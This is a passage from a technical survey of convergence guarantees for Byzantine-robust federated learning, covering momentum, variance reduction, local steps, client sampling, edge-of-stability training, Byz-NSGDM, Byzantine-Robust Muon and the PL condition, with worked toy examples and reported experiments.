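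In experiments with 25 clients on CIFAR-10, momentum generally improved every aggregation rule tested. When 5 of the clients used Baruch and colleagues' attack, centred clipping with momentum performed almost as well as training without attackers.

### Faster ways to remove the noise

Momentum removes only noise, so it leaves the floor of order κG² caused by differences between clients' data. Later methods remove the noise faster and differ in how they affect this floor.

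*Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues, 2022) proposes Byz-VR-MARINA. Clients occasionally compute an exact gradient over all their data. In between, they update it by adding the difference between two minibatch gradients, computed on the same examples at the new and old parameters. When the parameters have barely moved, the two gradients are nearly equal and most of their noise cancels. The theorem doesn't need a fixed bound σ² on the noise. However, when clients hold different data, the floor is higher by a factor equal to the number of minibatches in a client's dataset, which is ten for 500 examples in batches of 50.

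*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) avoids both the need for exact gradients and the higher floor. In its method, Byz-DM21, each client keeps a running average of its gradients and then a running average of that average. When the averages have a long memory, the second roughly halves the remaining noise. Clients send only a compressed version of what has changed, such as its largest entries. The theorem assumes L-smooth honest losses, noise with variance at most σ², a spread of at most G² everywhere, fewer than half the clients corrupted, and an aggregation rule with a finite κ. A variant, Byz-VR-DM21, adds variance reduction and also requires the loss on each example to be smooth.

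The table shows, without constants, how the number of rounds grows as the target gradient length ε shrinks, and where the squared gradient stops falling. Halving ε takes 16 times as many rounds if rounds grow as ε⁻⁴, and four times as many if they grow as ε⁻².

| Method | Rounds needed | Floor when clients' data differ |
|---|---|---|
| Client momentum | ε⁻⁴ | κG² |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | ε⁻² | κG² × minibatches per client |
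| Byz-DM21 | ε⁻⁴ | κG² |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | ε⁻³ | κG² |

Li and colleagues list a bound for Byz-DM21 that contains the term (κ + 1)^{3/2}σ²/ε⁴. Without attackers, κ is zero but the term is still σ²/ε⁴, so the bound hardly improves as honest clients are added. The matching term for an earlier single-momentum method in their comparison is κσ²/ε⁴, which vanishes when κ is zero. Byz-DM21's second average reduces the noise, but its proven bound is worse in this term.

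### Several local steps per round

When a client takes K local steps in a round, each step moves it closer to its own best model and further from the shared one, which is called client drift.

Even without an attack, drift can pull the model away from the minimum of the average loss. Suppose one honest client has the loss ½(θ − 1)² and another has 5(θ + 0.1)². Their average is lowest at θ = 0, where the two gradients are −1 and 1. With one local step per round, a model at 0 stays there because the gradients cancel. With ten local steps of size 0.1, the first client's model moves to 0.65, while the second's reaches its minimum at −0.1 after one step and stays there. The average is 0.28, and over further rounds the model settles at about 0.33. With ten local steps of size 0.001, it settles at about 0.004.

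*SLSGD* (2019), an early method for this setting, combined local steps with protection against poisoned clients when honest clients hold different data. Its stated tolerance covers a small number of clients that train on poisoned data, which is a narrower threat than clients that can send any vector.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, prove a theorem for smooth non-convex losses in which clients may send anything. They replace the average in federated averaging with any rule that has a finite κ, and they control drift through the step size. The local step size γ and the factor γₛ by which the server multiplies the combined update have to satisfy

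$$\gamma \le \frac{1}{16LK} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \gamma\,\gamma_s \le \frac{1}{36LK}$$

In the example above, L and K are both 10, so with γₛ = 1 the local step size can be at most about 0.0003, compared with 1/L = 0.1 in the exact-gradient proof. The K local steps together move the model about as far as a single step of size 1/(36L) would. People use local steps mainly to make more progress per round, which the theorem does not allow under these conditions.

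Local steps also help in the theorem by reducing gradient noise. A client that takes K small steps effectively sends the sum of K noisy gradients, and averaging over them cuts the variance from σ² to σ²/K. Momentum has a similar effect, but over many rounds instead of within one. In experiments on handwritten characters and CIFAR-10, raising K from 5 to 35 while shrinking the local steps improved accuracy against the stronger attacks.

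### When a round has a corrupted majority

By chance, the sample of clients in a round may contain more attackers than honest clients. Suppose that 30 of 150 clients are corrupted and the server samples 10. The probability that at least 6 of the 10 are corrupted is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\frac{\binom{30}{k}\binom{120}{10-k}}{\binom{150}{10}} \approx 0.0047$$

That is about one round in 213, so the probability that it happens at least once in 500 rounds is about 90%. A robust rule loses its guarantee even when exactly half the sample is corrupted, and the chance of 5 or more attackers is 2.8% per round. A single such round can undo the training, because the attackers can then place the model anywhere.

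Allouah and colleagues calculate how large the sample should be. Let q = *f*/*n* be the corrupted fraction of all clients, and let *p* be the required probability that attackers stay below half the sample in every one of T rounds. A sample of the following size is enough:

$$\left\lceil \frac{2\,\ln\!\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{-\ln\!\big(4q(1-q)\big)} \right\rceil + 2$$

For 500 rounds and a probability of 99%, the formula gives a sample of 26 clients if 10% are corrupted, 57 if 20% are and about 600 if 40% are. If it gives more clients than exist, the server uses all of them. Otherwise the total number of clients does not matter, so with 20% corrupted, 57 would be enough even for a network of a million phones. They also prove that this sample size is the smallest that works, up to a constant factor. In their test with 30 of 150 clients corrupted, training failed when the server sampled fewer than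 30 clients.

Even if no sample has a corrupted majority, the rule has to tolerate the most corrupted sample of the whole run, which makes κ larger. In an experiment by Allouah and colleagues with 15 of 150 clients corrupted (10%), the server sampled 26 clients and set the rule to tolerate 11 corrupted ones (42%). For the trimmed mean, this raises the proven κ from 0.84, when all clients participate, to 62. With a sample of 100, tolerating 27 is enough, and κ is 5.6. They also show that the gains from larger samples level off. With 10% corrupted and 500 rounds, sampling more than 369 clients lowers the error floor by at most a constant factor.

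### All three conditions together

Their theorem covers minibatch noise, local steps and client sampling at once. It assumes L-smooth honest losses, noise of at most σ² and a spread of at most G² everywhere. With probability at least *p*, no round contains more attackers than the rule tolerates. In that case, the expected squared gradient, averaged over all rounds, falls to at most

$$165\,\kappa\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+6G^2\right)$$

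as the number of rounds grows and the steps shrink suitably. The terms for the starting loss, sampling noise and drift all vanish. Here κ is the coefficient for the sample, not for the full set of clients.

The guarantee keeps the same form, but its constants are large. Even without noise, the floor is 990κG², compared with κG² for exact gradients and full participation. With the trimmed mean, the theorem bounds the gradient norm only by about 250G for the sample of 26, and by 29G when all 150 clients participate. Honest gradients may never be that large, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the floor depends on κ, K and G than for predicting its size.

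The noise term also remains because this algorithm keeps nothing from earlier rounds. Momentum would remove it, but only if each client takes part often enough to build up a running average. When 26 of 150 clients are sampled each round, each client appears about once every six rounds. In a network of a million phones, most clients would appear once or never. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether any method can close this gap.

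Earlier and concurrent theorems have different trade-offs. Allouah and colleagues compare their result with Data and Diggavi's (2021), which also covers local steps and sampling. The 2021 result assumes that attackers make up less than a third of every sample, and its floor grows in proportion to K and does not vanish even without attackers. Malinovsky and colleagues (2023) clip the updates so that even a corrupted majority can do only limited damage in a round. But all clients have to take part in a random fraction of rounds, and the floor is inversely proportional to that fraction.

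In Byz-DM21, every client sends an update in every round, after computing a single gradient. The same is true of the normalised momentum method in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026), which makes every server step the same length. Its theorem relaxes the smoothness assumption but not the assumptions about which clients take part. The theorem bounds the length of the gradient by a term that shrinks like T^{−1/4} plus a floor of 4κG, where κ is defined without squares.

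## Do neural networks meet the smoothness and step-size conditions?

Nearly every guarantee so far requires a finite smoothness constant L and a step size γ of at most about 1/L. For some neural networks, even tiny ones, the loss has no such L. Larger networks often train well with step sizes too large for the descent lemma, the inequality that guarantees a lower loss after each step.

### A two-parameter network

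Take a network that multiplies its input by u and then by v. If its only training example has input 1 and target 1, the loss is ½(uv − 1)². This loss is zero wherever uv = 1, so the minimisers form a curved valley that passes through (1, 1) and runs on to points such as (100, 0.01). The curvature follows from the matrix of second derivatives:

$$\nabla^2\mathcal{L}(u,v)=\begin{pmatrix} v^2 & 2uv-1\\ 2uv-1 & u^2\end{pmatrix}$$

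When u = v, the steepest curvature is along the diagonal and equals 3u² − 1. Along the valley it equals u² + v².

| u | v | Loss | Gradient length | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 4,900.5 | 1,400 | 299 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

The curvature grows without limit, so no single L bounds it for all parameter values. The largest stable step size also depends on the parameter values. Gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) with any γ below 1, but at (100, 0.01) only with γ below 0.0002.

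### Networks with kinks

Most networks also contain activation functions. The common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. With a ReLU after the first multiplication, the toy loss becomes ½(v·max(0, u) − 1)². At u = 0 and v = 1, its slope in u is 0 on the left and −1 on the right, so the loss has no gradient there and is not smooth for any L. For negative u, the loss is flat at ½. If an attacker pushes u below zero, the honest gradient becomes zero and training stops.

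At a kink, training software picks a value for the slope, usually the slope on one side. A convergence result covers this practice for "tame" functions, which include practically all networks in use because the class allows any finite combination of pieces built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms. If the steps shrink suitably and the parameters stay bounded, subgradient descent approaches points that are stationary in a generalised sense. The result gives no convergence rate, and it requires the gradient errors to average out over time, a condition an attacker can violate by introducing errors that point the same way in every round.

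Li, Song and colleagues (2022), in *A Convergence Theory for Federated Average*, do obtain a rate for federated averaging without smoothness. They replace the descent lemma's starting inequality with

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta') \le \mathcal{L}(\theta)+\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta),\theta'-\theta\rangle+b\,\|\theta'-\theta\|^2+a\,\|\theta'-\theta\|\sqrt{\mathcal{L}(\theta)}$$

The last term allows for kinks, but this allowance shrinks as the loss approaches zero. The analysis also assumes that the squared gradient stays between two fixed multiples of the loss, with a matching condition on how fast gradients change. The loss then shrinks by a constant factor per round, down to a level that depends on the minibatch noise. The formula for this factor is below 1 only if *a* is less than ½, a condition the theorem does not list.

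Li, Song and colleagues justify these assumptions with earlier proofs for very wide networks close to their random starting point. The theorem covers only honest clients. In the ReLU example, the attacker pushes the model to a point where the gradient is zero but the loss is not, so the assumptions fail there.

### Training at the edge of stability

A lack of smoothness far away would not matter if training stayed where the curvature is low. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the largest curvature, which they call sharpness, while training networks with exact gradients. The sharpness rose to about 2/γ, the value above which gradient descent on a quadratic loss overshoots by more at each step, and then hovered at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling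 over longer periods.

In one run on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, γ was 0.01 and the curvature rose to 200. The model then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. Training recovered, and the loss kept falling, though unevenly. In another run, Cohen and colleagues cut the step size partway through, and the curvature immediately rose towards the new, higher limit. The step size therefore determines the curvature, whereas convergence proofs assume a fixed L and derive the step size from it.

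Steps small enough to avoid this are possible, but they make training slow. When Cohen and colleagues trained VGG, a standard image classifier, with almost infinitely small steps, its largest curvature rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout would require γ to be less than 0.0009 and training to take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 steps at γ = 0.16.

The toy network shows how training can recover from too long a step. Suppose γ is 0.1 and training starts at u = 5 and v = 0.202. The loss is only 0.00005, but the curvature is about 25, which is above 2/γ = 20. Each step multiplies uv − 1 by about −1.5 at first, and the loss reaches 8.4 after 16 steps. Each step also multiplies u² − v² by 1 − γ²(uv − 1)². As u² − v² shrinks, the model moves to where the loss is less curved. It settles near u = 3.57 and v = 0.28, where the curvature is 12.8, below 20.

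There was no attacker in this example, so a sudden jump in the loss is not by itself evidence of poisoning.

The toy network ends well below the limit of 20. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that this is common for two-layer networks, whereas larger networks end just below 2/γ. They constructed a simple function that also ends just below 2/γ and proved why this happens for starting points in a large region. Researchers are still working on a general theory, and one recent attempt is *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

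The curvature matches 2/γ only when gradients are exact. With minibatches it need not settle at any fixed value, although larger steps and smaller batches both lead to flatter regions. The curvature also rises less in wide networks and on easy tasks.

Momentum, which many robust methods rely on, raises the stability limit on curvature. Cohen and colleagues found that the curvature then rises to the higher limit too. For client momentum with α = 0.1, the limit on a quadratic loss is 38/γ. The theorem for client momentum requires γ ≤ α/(8L), so the curvature can be at most 0.0125/γ. If a network trained this way reaches its stability limit, its curvature will be about 3,000 times the theorem's maximum.

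### Measurements in federated training

Federated training shows similar behaviour. In *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization*, Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) split 5,000 CIFAR-10 images among eight clients. Each client computed exact gradients and took 32 local steps per round with γ = 0.01. Under federated averaging, the largest curvature of the clients' losses levelled off at about 550 when all clients had the same kind of data and about 350 when their data differed strongly. Doubling the step size halved this level, while changing the number of local steps had almost no effect.

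Allouah and colleagues' theorem for robust training with K local steps requires a step size γ ≤ 1/(16LK), where L is the smoothness constant. With these settings, L could be at most 0.2, but the measured curvature was 1,800 to 2,800 times higher than that limit.

The same study also suggests a problem for defences that reuse old gradients. SCAFFOLD, a method for heterogeneous data, corrects each client's local steps with gradients from the previous round. This works if gradients change little between rounds, which smoothness and small steps are supposed to ensure. Khandelwal and colleagues found that SCAFFOLD's estimate of the overall gradient became much less accurate as curvature rose. Defences that use client momentum or variance reduction also depend on gradients from earlier rounds, so they could lose accuracy in the same way. The experiments did not test these defences and had no corrupted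 clients.

On MNIST and the similar Fashion-MNIST, the curvature fell and then plateaued, and the loss often decreased steadily. MNIST is a common test for robust aggregation, but success on it is weak evidence that a smoothness-based proof would apply to a harder task.

### Letting the curvature grow with the gradient

One response is to weaken the assumption. A twice-differentiable loss is (L₀, L₁)-smooth if

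$$\|\nabla^2\mathcal{L}(\theta)\| \le L_0+L_1\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|$$

The left side is the largest curvature in absolute value. Ordinary smoothness is the case L₁ = 0. Zhang and colleagues proposed the condition in 2020 after observing that the curvature during training often rises and falls with the length of the gradient. For example, the curvature of θ⁴ is 12θ², which has no upper bound, but θ⁴ satisfies the condition with L₀ = 16 and L₁ = 1 because its gradient grows faster than its curvature.

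The toy network does not satisfy the condition. At u = 100 and v = 0.01 the gradient is zero, so L₀ alone would have to be at least 10,000. At u = 1,000 and v = 0.001 it would have to be at least a million. Bolatov and colleagues list networks with certain activation functions and high-degree polynomial losses among the functions that meet the condition. The toy loss fails to meet it, despite being a polynomial of degree four, because some of its sharpest points are minima, where the gradient is zero.

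### Byz-NSGDM

Bolatov and colleagues' method, Byz-NSGDM, is designed for (L₀, L₁)-smooth losses. Each honest client sends a running average of its gradients. The server combines the clients' vectors with a robust rule into a single vector m and then takes a step of fixed length:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\gamma\,\frac{m_t}{\|m_t\|}$$

The gradient of θ⁴ at θ = 10 is 4,000, so an ordinary step with γ = 0.1 would land at −390, and the next would overshoot much farther. A normalised step always has length γ, so it lands at 9.9, and attackers can influence only its direction. If γ is at most 1/(2L₁), the bound on the curvature at most doubles within one step, so the proof can control the change in the loss.

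The cost is that the server takes a full-length step even when the honest gradient is tiny and most of m is error. If e is the difference between m and the honest gradient, then, up to terms of order γ²,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) \le \mathcal{L}(\theta_{t-1})-\gamma\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t-1})\|+2\gamma\,\|e_t\|$$

The proof therefore guarantees progress only while the honest gradient is more than twice as long as the error. It bounds the rule's error by κ (defined without squares) times the average distance between two honest vectors. That average is at most 2G once noise and old momentum have faded, so the error is at most 2κG. Doubling this bound, as the inequality requires, gives the error floor 4κG (4κζ in the paper's notation).

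For a run of T rounds, the theorem sets γ to γ₀/(T + 1)^{3/4} and the weight of each new gradient to 1/√(T + 1). The bound on the smallest expected gradient length across the rounds then shrinks toward its floor at least as fast as T^{−1/4}.

Bolatov and colleagues prove that κ is 2(1 + *f*/(*n* − 2*f*)) for the geometric median. For the coordinate-wise median, their bound is √*d* times as large, where *d* is the number of parameters. Their MNIST experiment had 20 clients, 3 of them corrupted, and a network with about 109,000 parameters, which gives a floor of 9.7G for the geometric median and about 3,200G for the coordinate-wise median.

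The clients' vectors also went through nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each vector with the average of the *n* − *f* vectors closest to it. Under Bolatov and colleagues' bound, adding mixing raises the geometric median's κ from 2.4 to more than 4.1, although mixing is meant to reduce the effect of heterogeneity.

The bound also shrinks too slowly for the guarantee to cover the experiment's 1,500 rounds. Even in the most favourable case (the geometric median without mixing, no noise, identical data, an ordinary smooth loss and the best γ₀), the bound needs about 24,000 rounds to fall below the largest gradient such a loss could have had at the start.

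In the experiment, each client held images of only a few digits. When the corrupted clients reversed the sign of their gradients, Byz-NSGDM reached 86% accuracy with all three rules tested. Momentum without normalisation reached about 82% with a shrinking step and 77–79% with a constant one. When the attackers shifted labels, or behaved honestly for 50 rounds and then sent reversed gradients, all methods scored between 88% and 96%, and none was consistently best.

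Bolatov and colleagues also trained a small GPT, a language model with 0.4 million parameters, to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. Again, 3 of 20 clients were corrupted. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of characters that remain plausible as the next one. All methods reduced it from above 60 to about 10–12. Byz-NSGDM ended between 10.1 and 10.7 across nine combinations of attack and aggregation rule. They report no results without an attack, so it is unclear how much the poisoning affected perplexity.

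Bolatov and colleagues acknowledge that both experiments departed from the theorem's schedule, using steps that shrank like 1/√*t* in round *t* and a fixed momentum weight. They did not measure L₀ or L₁ for either network. Their remaining test used the function ‖θ‖⁴, which does satisfy the assumption, and normalisation roughly halved the final gradient compared with a constant step. But that run started where the largest curvature was 120 and moved towards lower curvature, so an ordinary smoothness bound would have covered a run with small enough steps.

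### Byzantine-Robust Muon

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) extends fixed-length steps to Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices. Muon changes the momentum matrix so that it stretches every direction by the same amount. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.1 becomes one with entries 1 and 1, whereas dividing the original matrix by its length would give about 1 and 0.01. In practice, five rounds of matrix multiplication approximate this change.

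The method is more elaborate than Byz-NSGDM, but its smoothness assumption is stronger. Every honest client's loss must have a single finite L that holds for all parameter settings, with changes in the parameters and in the gradient measured in norms suited to matrices, and the toy network has no such L.

The theorem also limits how much honest clients may differ:

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\|_* \le B\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\|_*+G$$

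For a matrix, the norm with the star is the sum of the singular values, the amounts by which the matrix stretches different directions. Let *a* be the factor by which the rule's error can exceed the average distance between two honest vectors. The theorem requires 4*a*B < 1, and the average gradient norm over the run then falls to

$$\frac{4aG}{1-4aB}$$

as the number of rounds grows and the steps shrink suitably. Malinovsky and colleagues note that *a* is at least ½ in the worst case. B must then be below ½, and the floor is at least 2G, rising to 10G if B is 0.4.

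The toy network breaks this condition as well. Suppose one honest client has the target 0.5 and another has 1.5. Their gradients differ by the vector (v, u), which has length 100 at (100, 0.01), although the average honest gradient there is zero. This difference grows without limit farther along the valley, where the average gradient remains zero. Since the term with B is also zero there, no finite G is large enough.

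In the main image experiment, 5 of 25 clients were corrupted, and the honest clients held very different mixes of CIFAR-10 classes. The server averaged the clients' vectors in random pairs and took a geometric median of the results. One attack shifted each coordinate of the honest average by about 0.45 standard deviations in the direction opposite its sign. Under this attack, ResNet-18, an 11-million-parameter network, reached 74.0% accuracy when trained with Muon, compared with 88.0% without corrupted clients. The next best method, which used only the signs of the aggregated momentum, reached 41.3%. But Muon's accuracy on its worst class fell from 72.4% to 25.1%.

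Much of Muon's lead comes from faster training. In a separate comparison without an attack, Muon reached 88.6% accuracy, while a method that normalised each weight matrix by its ordinary length reached 50.8%. When Malinovsky and colleagues started both methods from the same trained model, Muon scored 91.4% and the other method 90.8% without an attack. Under an attack that sent −5 times the honest average, Muon scored 85.0% and the other method 82.4%. Muon lost 1.9 points less accuracy than the other method, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.3. Under a stronger version of the shift attack, the difference was 0.8 points and the interval included zero.

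Accuracy was much lower in a test with better-informed attackers. In each round, they tried four candidate messages on the geometric-median rule and sent the one that harmed its output most. When the server used that rule, Muon's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 36.5%. With plain averaging, it fell from 88.7% to 10.0%, no better than guessing, even though the attackers still chose their messages by testing them on the geometric median.

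Longer momentum also did not always help. Under the milder shift attack, accuracy was 73.4% without momentum and 82.7% when each new gradient had a weight of 0.3. Lower weights, which make the momentum longer, reduced accuracy to 74.0% at 0.1 and 51.0% at 0.03. This may be because old gradients become misleading when the curvature is high, as Khandelwal and colleagues observed with SCAFFOLD.

Malinovsky and colleagues trained a 38-million-parameter language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, with seven honest clients and two others. The table shows perplexity per byte, so its figures can't be compared with those for Shakespeare. AdamW is a widely used optimiser that scales each parameter's step separately.

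| Method | No attack | Strong shift | −5 × honest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient steps | 5.04 | 7.03 | 8.04 |
| Normalised steps | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.60 |
| AdamW | 2.27 | 2.36 | 2.32 |
| Muon | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.88 |

The attacks did serious damage only to ordinary gradient steps, which fits the idea that limiting step length helps against poisoning. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the step size chosen for ordinary steps was the largest one tried, and a larger one might have done better. Malinovsky and colleagues say that their neural-network results neither verify the theorem's assumptions nor measure its constants.

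### When attackers influence the path

The descent lemma only uses the curvature on the straight line between one model and the next, so a proof does not need a smoothness constant for the whole parameter space. The proof still works if the curvature on all these lines stays below some L and γ is at most 1/L. Without an attack, the toy network can meet this weaker condition. With small steps, the absolute value of u² − v² never increases and uv approaches 1, so the curvature never rises much above 25 in a run that starts at u = 5 and v = 0.202.

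Attackers can change the path that training takes. Suppose the toy model has reached (1, 1), γ is 0.1, and the attackers can shift the aggregated gradient by 0.1 in each round. They can then move the model along the valley by 0.01 per round. The honest gradient does not counteract this, because the loss is zero everywhere in the valley. After about 360 rounds the curvature passes 20, and ordinary gradient steps become unstable. Until then the honest loss is practically zero, so a server that monitored it would not detect the attack.

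Moving along the valley can also make the attackers more powerful. If the honest clients have different targets, the differences between their gradients grow in proportion to the length of (u, v). When the curvature reaches 20, those differences and the error that a robust rule may allow are both about three times as large as at (1, 1).

A proof for the attacked case therefore needs a curvature bound that holds everywhere the attackers could steer the model. Fixed-length steps limit how far they can steer it. Under the schedule for Byz-NSGDM, the model can move at most about γ₀T^{1/4} in T rounds. In the toy network, the largest curvature within that distance grows roughly like √T. When this curvature is substituted into the theorem, its growth outweighs the factor T^{−1/4}, so the bound gets worse with more rounds unless γ₀ also shrinks.

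Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly before each step, limits the model's norm regardless of the number of rounds. If each step has length γ and weight decay shrinks the parameters by a fraction λ, the norm never exceeds the larger of γ/λ and its starting value. Malinovsky and colleagues prove this for their method, whatever the attackers send. In their main image experiment with Muon, γ was 0.01 and λ was 0.0001, so the limit is 100 unless the model starts beyond it. If u and v can each be as large as 100, the toy network's curvature can reach about 30,000. That is a finite L, but it would require steps hundreds of times shorter than 0.01.

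Their theorem for general non-convex losses covers only the version without weight decay. The theorem for the version with weight decay assumes that the loss is star-convex, meaning that on the straight line from any point to the minimiser, the loss never exceeds the linear interpolation of its values at those two points. The toy network fails this condition too, because its loss is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at their midpoint.

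## Can a large network behave as if its loss were convex?

A large network can behave this way to some extent. Networks with far more parameters than training examples often reach a training loss near zero, and a condition weaker than convexity explains why gradient descent reaches it quickly. The same condition limits the damage from poisoning, and the error floor falls to zero if a single model fits all honest data exactly. However, the existing proofs apply only to networks so wide that they can fit each client's data separately, and this flexibility makes honest clients with unusual data look like attackers.

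### Fast convergence without convexity

A loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition if, for some μ > 0,

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_*\big)$$

where ℒ with the star is the lowest value of the loss. Every μ-strongly convex loss satisfies it. The gradient can be zero only where the loss is lowest, so every stationary point is a global minimum.

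The proof of convergence takes two steps. With γ = 1/L, the descent lemma says that each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇ℒ(θ)‖²/(2L). By the PL condition, this drop is at least μ/L times the remaining gap, so

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1})-\mathcal{L}_* \le \left(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\right)\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)-\mathcal{L}_*\big)$$

The gap shrinks by a constant factor per round, which optimisation theorists call a linear rate.

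The two-parameter network from the previous section, with loss ½(uv − 1)², shows how a non-convex loss can meet the PL condition. The loss is not convex because its minimisers lie on the curve uv = 1. The squared gradient of the loss is exactly 2(u² + v²) times the loss itself. The PL condition therefore holds in any region where u² + v² stays above some positive μ, and it fails only at u = v = 0.

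Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, show that when a network has more parameters than examples, its loss is typically not convex even in a small neighbourhood of a minimum. The minimisers form a curved surface, so the midpoint of two nearby minimisers is generally not a minimiser, as it would be if the loss were convex.

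The PL condition does not determine which minimiser training reaches. If an attack stops, the loss recovers, but the model may reach a different minimiser than it would have without the attack.

### The bound under attack

Allouah and colleagues extend this proof to poisoned training in *Robust Distributed Learning*. They assume that the spread of the honest gradients is at most G² + B²‖∇ℒ_H(θ)‖², so honest clients may differ more where the overall gradient is large. An aggregation rule with coefficient κ then has a squared error of at most κ times this amount. Adding this error to the descent lemma and applying the PL condition gives

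$$\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_{t+1})-\mathcal{L}_* \le \left(1-\frac{\mu(1-\kappa B^2)}{L}\right)\big(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_t)-\mathcal{L}_*\big)+\frac{\kappa G^2}{2L}$$

and, after T rounds,

$$\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_T)-\mathcal{L}_* \le \frac{\kappa G^2}{2\mu(1-\kappa B^2)}+e^{-\frac{\mu}{L}(1-\kappa B^2)T}\big(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}_*\big)$$

The theorem requires κB² < 1, a step size of 1/L, and exact gradients from all honest clients in every round. With B = 0, the floor equals the one for strongly convex losses. As κB² approaches 1, the floor rises and training slows. At κB² = 0.9, the bound requires ten times as many rounds as with B = 0. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether any method could avoid this slowdown.

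They tested a version of the bound on linear regression, where μ and L are easy to compute. Each of 20 honest clients held one data point, and between 1 and 19 corrupted clients joined them. On a logarithmic scale, the measured loss gap and the bound rose similarly as the number of corrupted clients grew. But once more than a quarter of the clients were corrupted, the bound exceeded the loss at the start of training, so it was uninformative.

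The floor depends on G, which can be zero. If one model fits all honest data exactly, every honest client's gradient is zero at that model, so the gradients don't differ there. When G is zero, the error the attackers cause is at most √κ·B times the length of the honest gradient, so it shrinks as the model improves. Minibatch noise and client drift also disappear at such a model, because each example's gradient is zero there.

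Suppose half the honest clients train the toy network on input 1 with target 1, and the other half on input 2 with target 2. Both groups fit their data whenever uv = 1. Their gradients always point in the same direction, but the second group's are four times as long, so G = 0 and B = 0.6. With the trimmed mean and 10 corrupted clients out of 100, κB² is 0.30. The honest loss then converges to zero despite the attack, provided the model stays where the curvature is bounded and u² + v² is not too small.

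### How many attackers the zero floor allows

B is rarely as small as 0.6. Allouah and colleagues prove that if each honest client's loss is convex and smooth, and the honest loss satisfies the PL condition, the heterogeneity assumption holds with

$$B^2 = \frac{2L_{\max}}{\mu}-1$$

where L_max is the largest smoothness constant of any honest client's loss. If L_max/μ is 100, which is modest, B² is 199. Since no rule has a κ below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), the condition κB² < 1 requires

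$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} = \frac{1}{201}$$

The theorem therefore covers a single attacker only if there are at least 202 clients. With the proven κ of the trimmed mean, the minimum is about 1,200. The two medians and Krum have proven κs above 4 with even one attacker, so the theorem cannot cover them at this B, however many honest clients join.

An exact fit, where one model minimises every honest client's loss, allows a smaller B, and the argument does not need convexity. One gradient step of size 1/Lᵢ lowers client *i*'s loss by at least ‖∇ℒᵢ(θ)‖²/(2Lᵢ). The loss cannot fall below its minimum, so the squared gradient norm is at most 2Lᵢ times the gap between the client's loss and that minimum. With an exact fit, averaging these inequalities over the honest clients and applying the PL condition gives G = 0 and B² = L_max/μ − 1. If L_max/μ is 100, B² is 99 and the limit on *f*/*n*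 is 1/101.

This limit can be unavoidable. Suppose that, of 100 clients, ten have the loss ½(θ − 1)², another ten have ½(θ + 1)², and the other 80 have a constant loss. Either group of ten could be the attackers. The best model is θ = 1 if the first group is honest and θ = −1 if the second is, and the server has no way to choose between them. In both cases, one model fits all honest clients exactly, L_max/μ is 9, and B² is 8, so the limit is 1/10, which equals the fraction of corrupted clients. This example has G = 0 and is a limiting case of the construction by Allouah and colleagues, whose impossibility theorem assumes G > 0.

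A nearly exact fit still gives a low floor. If client losses are never negative and the lowest honest loss is ε instead of 0, the same calculation gives G² = 2L_max·ε. The trimmed mean achieves κ = 0.005 with one attacker among about 1,200 clients. With that κ and L_max/μ = 100, the final loss gap is at most about ε.

### Why wide networks satisfy the condition near their start

Liu and colleagues prove that sufficiently wide networks satisfy the PL condition in a region around their random starting point. Their argument, for squared error on N training examples, uses the tangent kernel. Each example gives a gradient of the network's output with respect to all parameters, and the kernel is the N × N matrix of inner products between these gradients. If its smallest eigenvalue is at least μ, the total loss, ½ times the sum of the squared errors, satisfies the PL condition with that μ. The toy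 network with one example has a 1 × 1 kernel, whose only entry is u² + v².

The smallest eigenvalue can be positive only if there are at least as many parameters as examples, or as many as examples times classes for a classifier. The proof then runs as follows:

1. At a random starting point, the kernel of a wide network has a smallest eigenvalue λ₀ above zero, unless the data are degenerate (two identical inputs, for instance).
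2. The outputs of a wide network are nearly linear in its parameters. Within a distance R of the start, their second derivatives are of order R^{3h}/√m, where *h* is the number of hidden layers and *m* the width of the narrowest one. The kernel therefore hardly changes in this region.
3. Gradient descent does not travel far. Because the loss shrinks by a constant factor per step, the steps shrink too, and the length of the whole path is at most of order 1/μ.

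For a network with a linear output layer, the second step gives the PL condition throughout the region, for any μ below λ₀, if the width is at least of order

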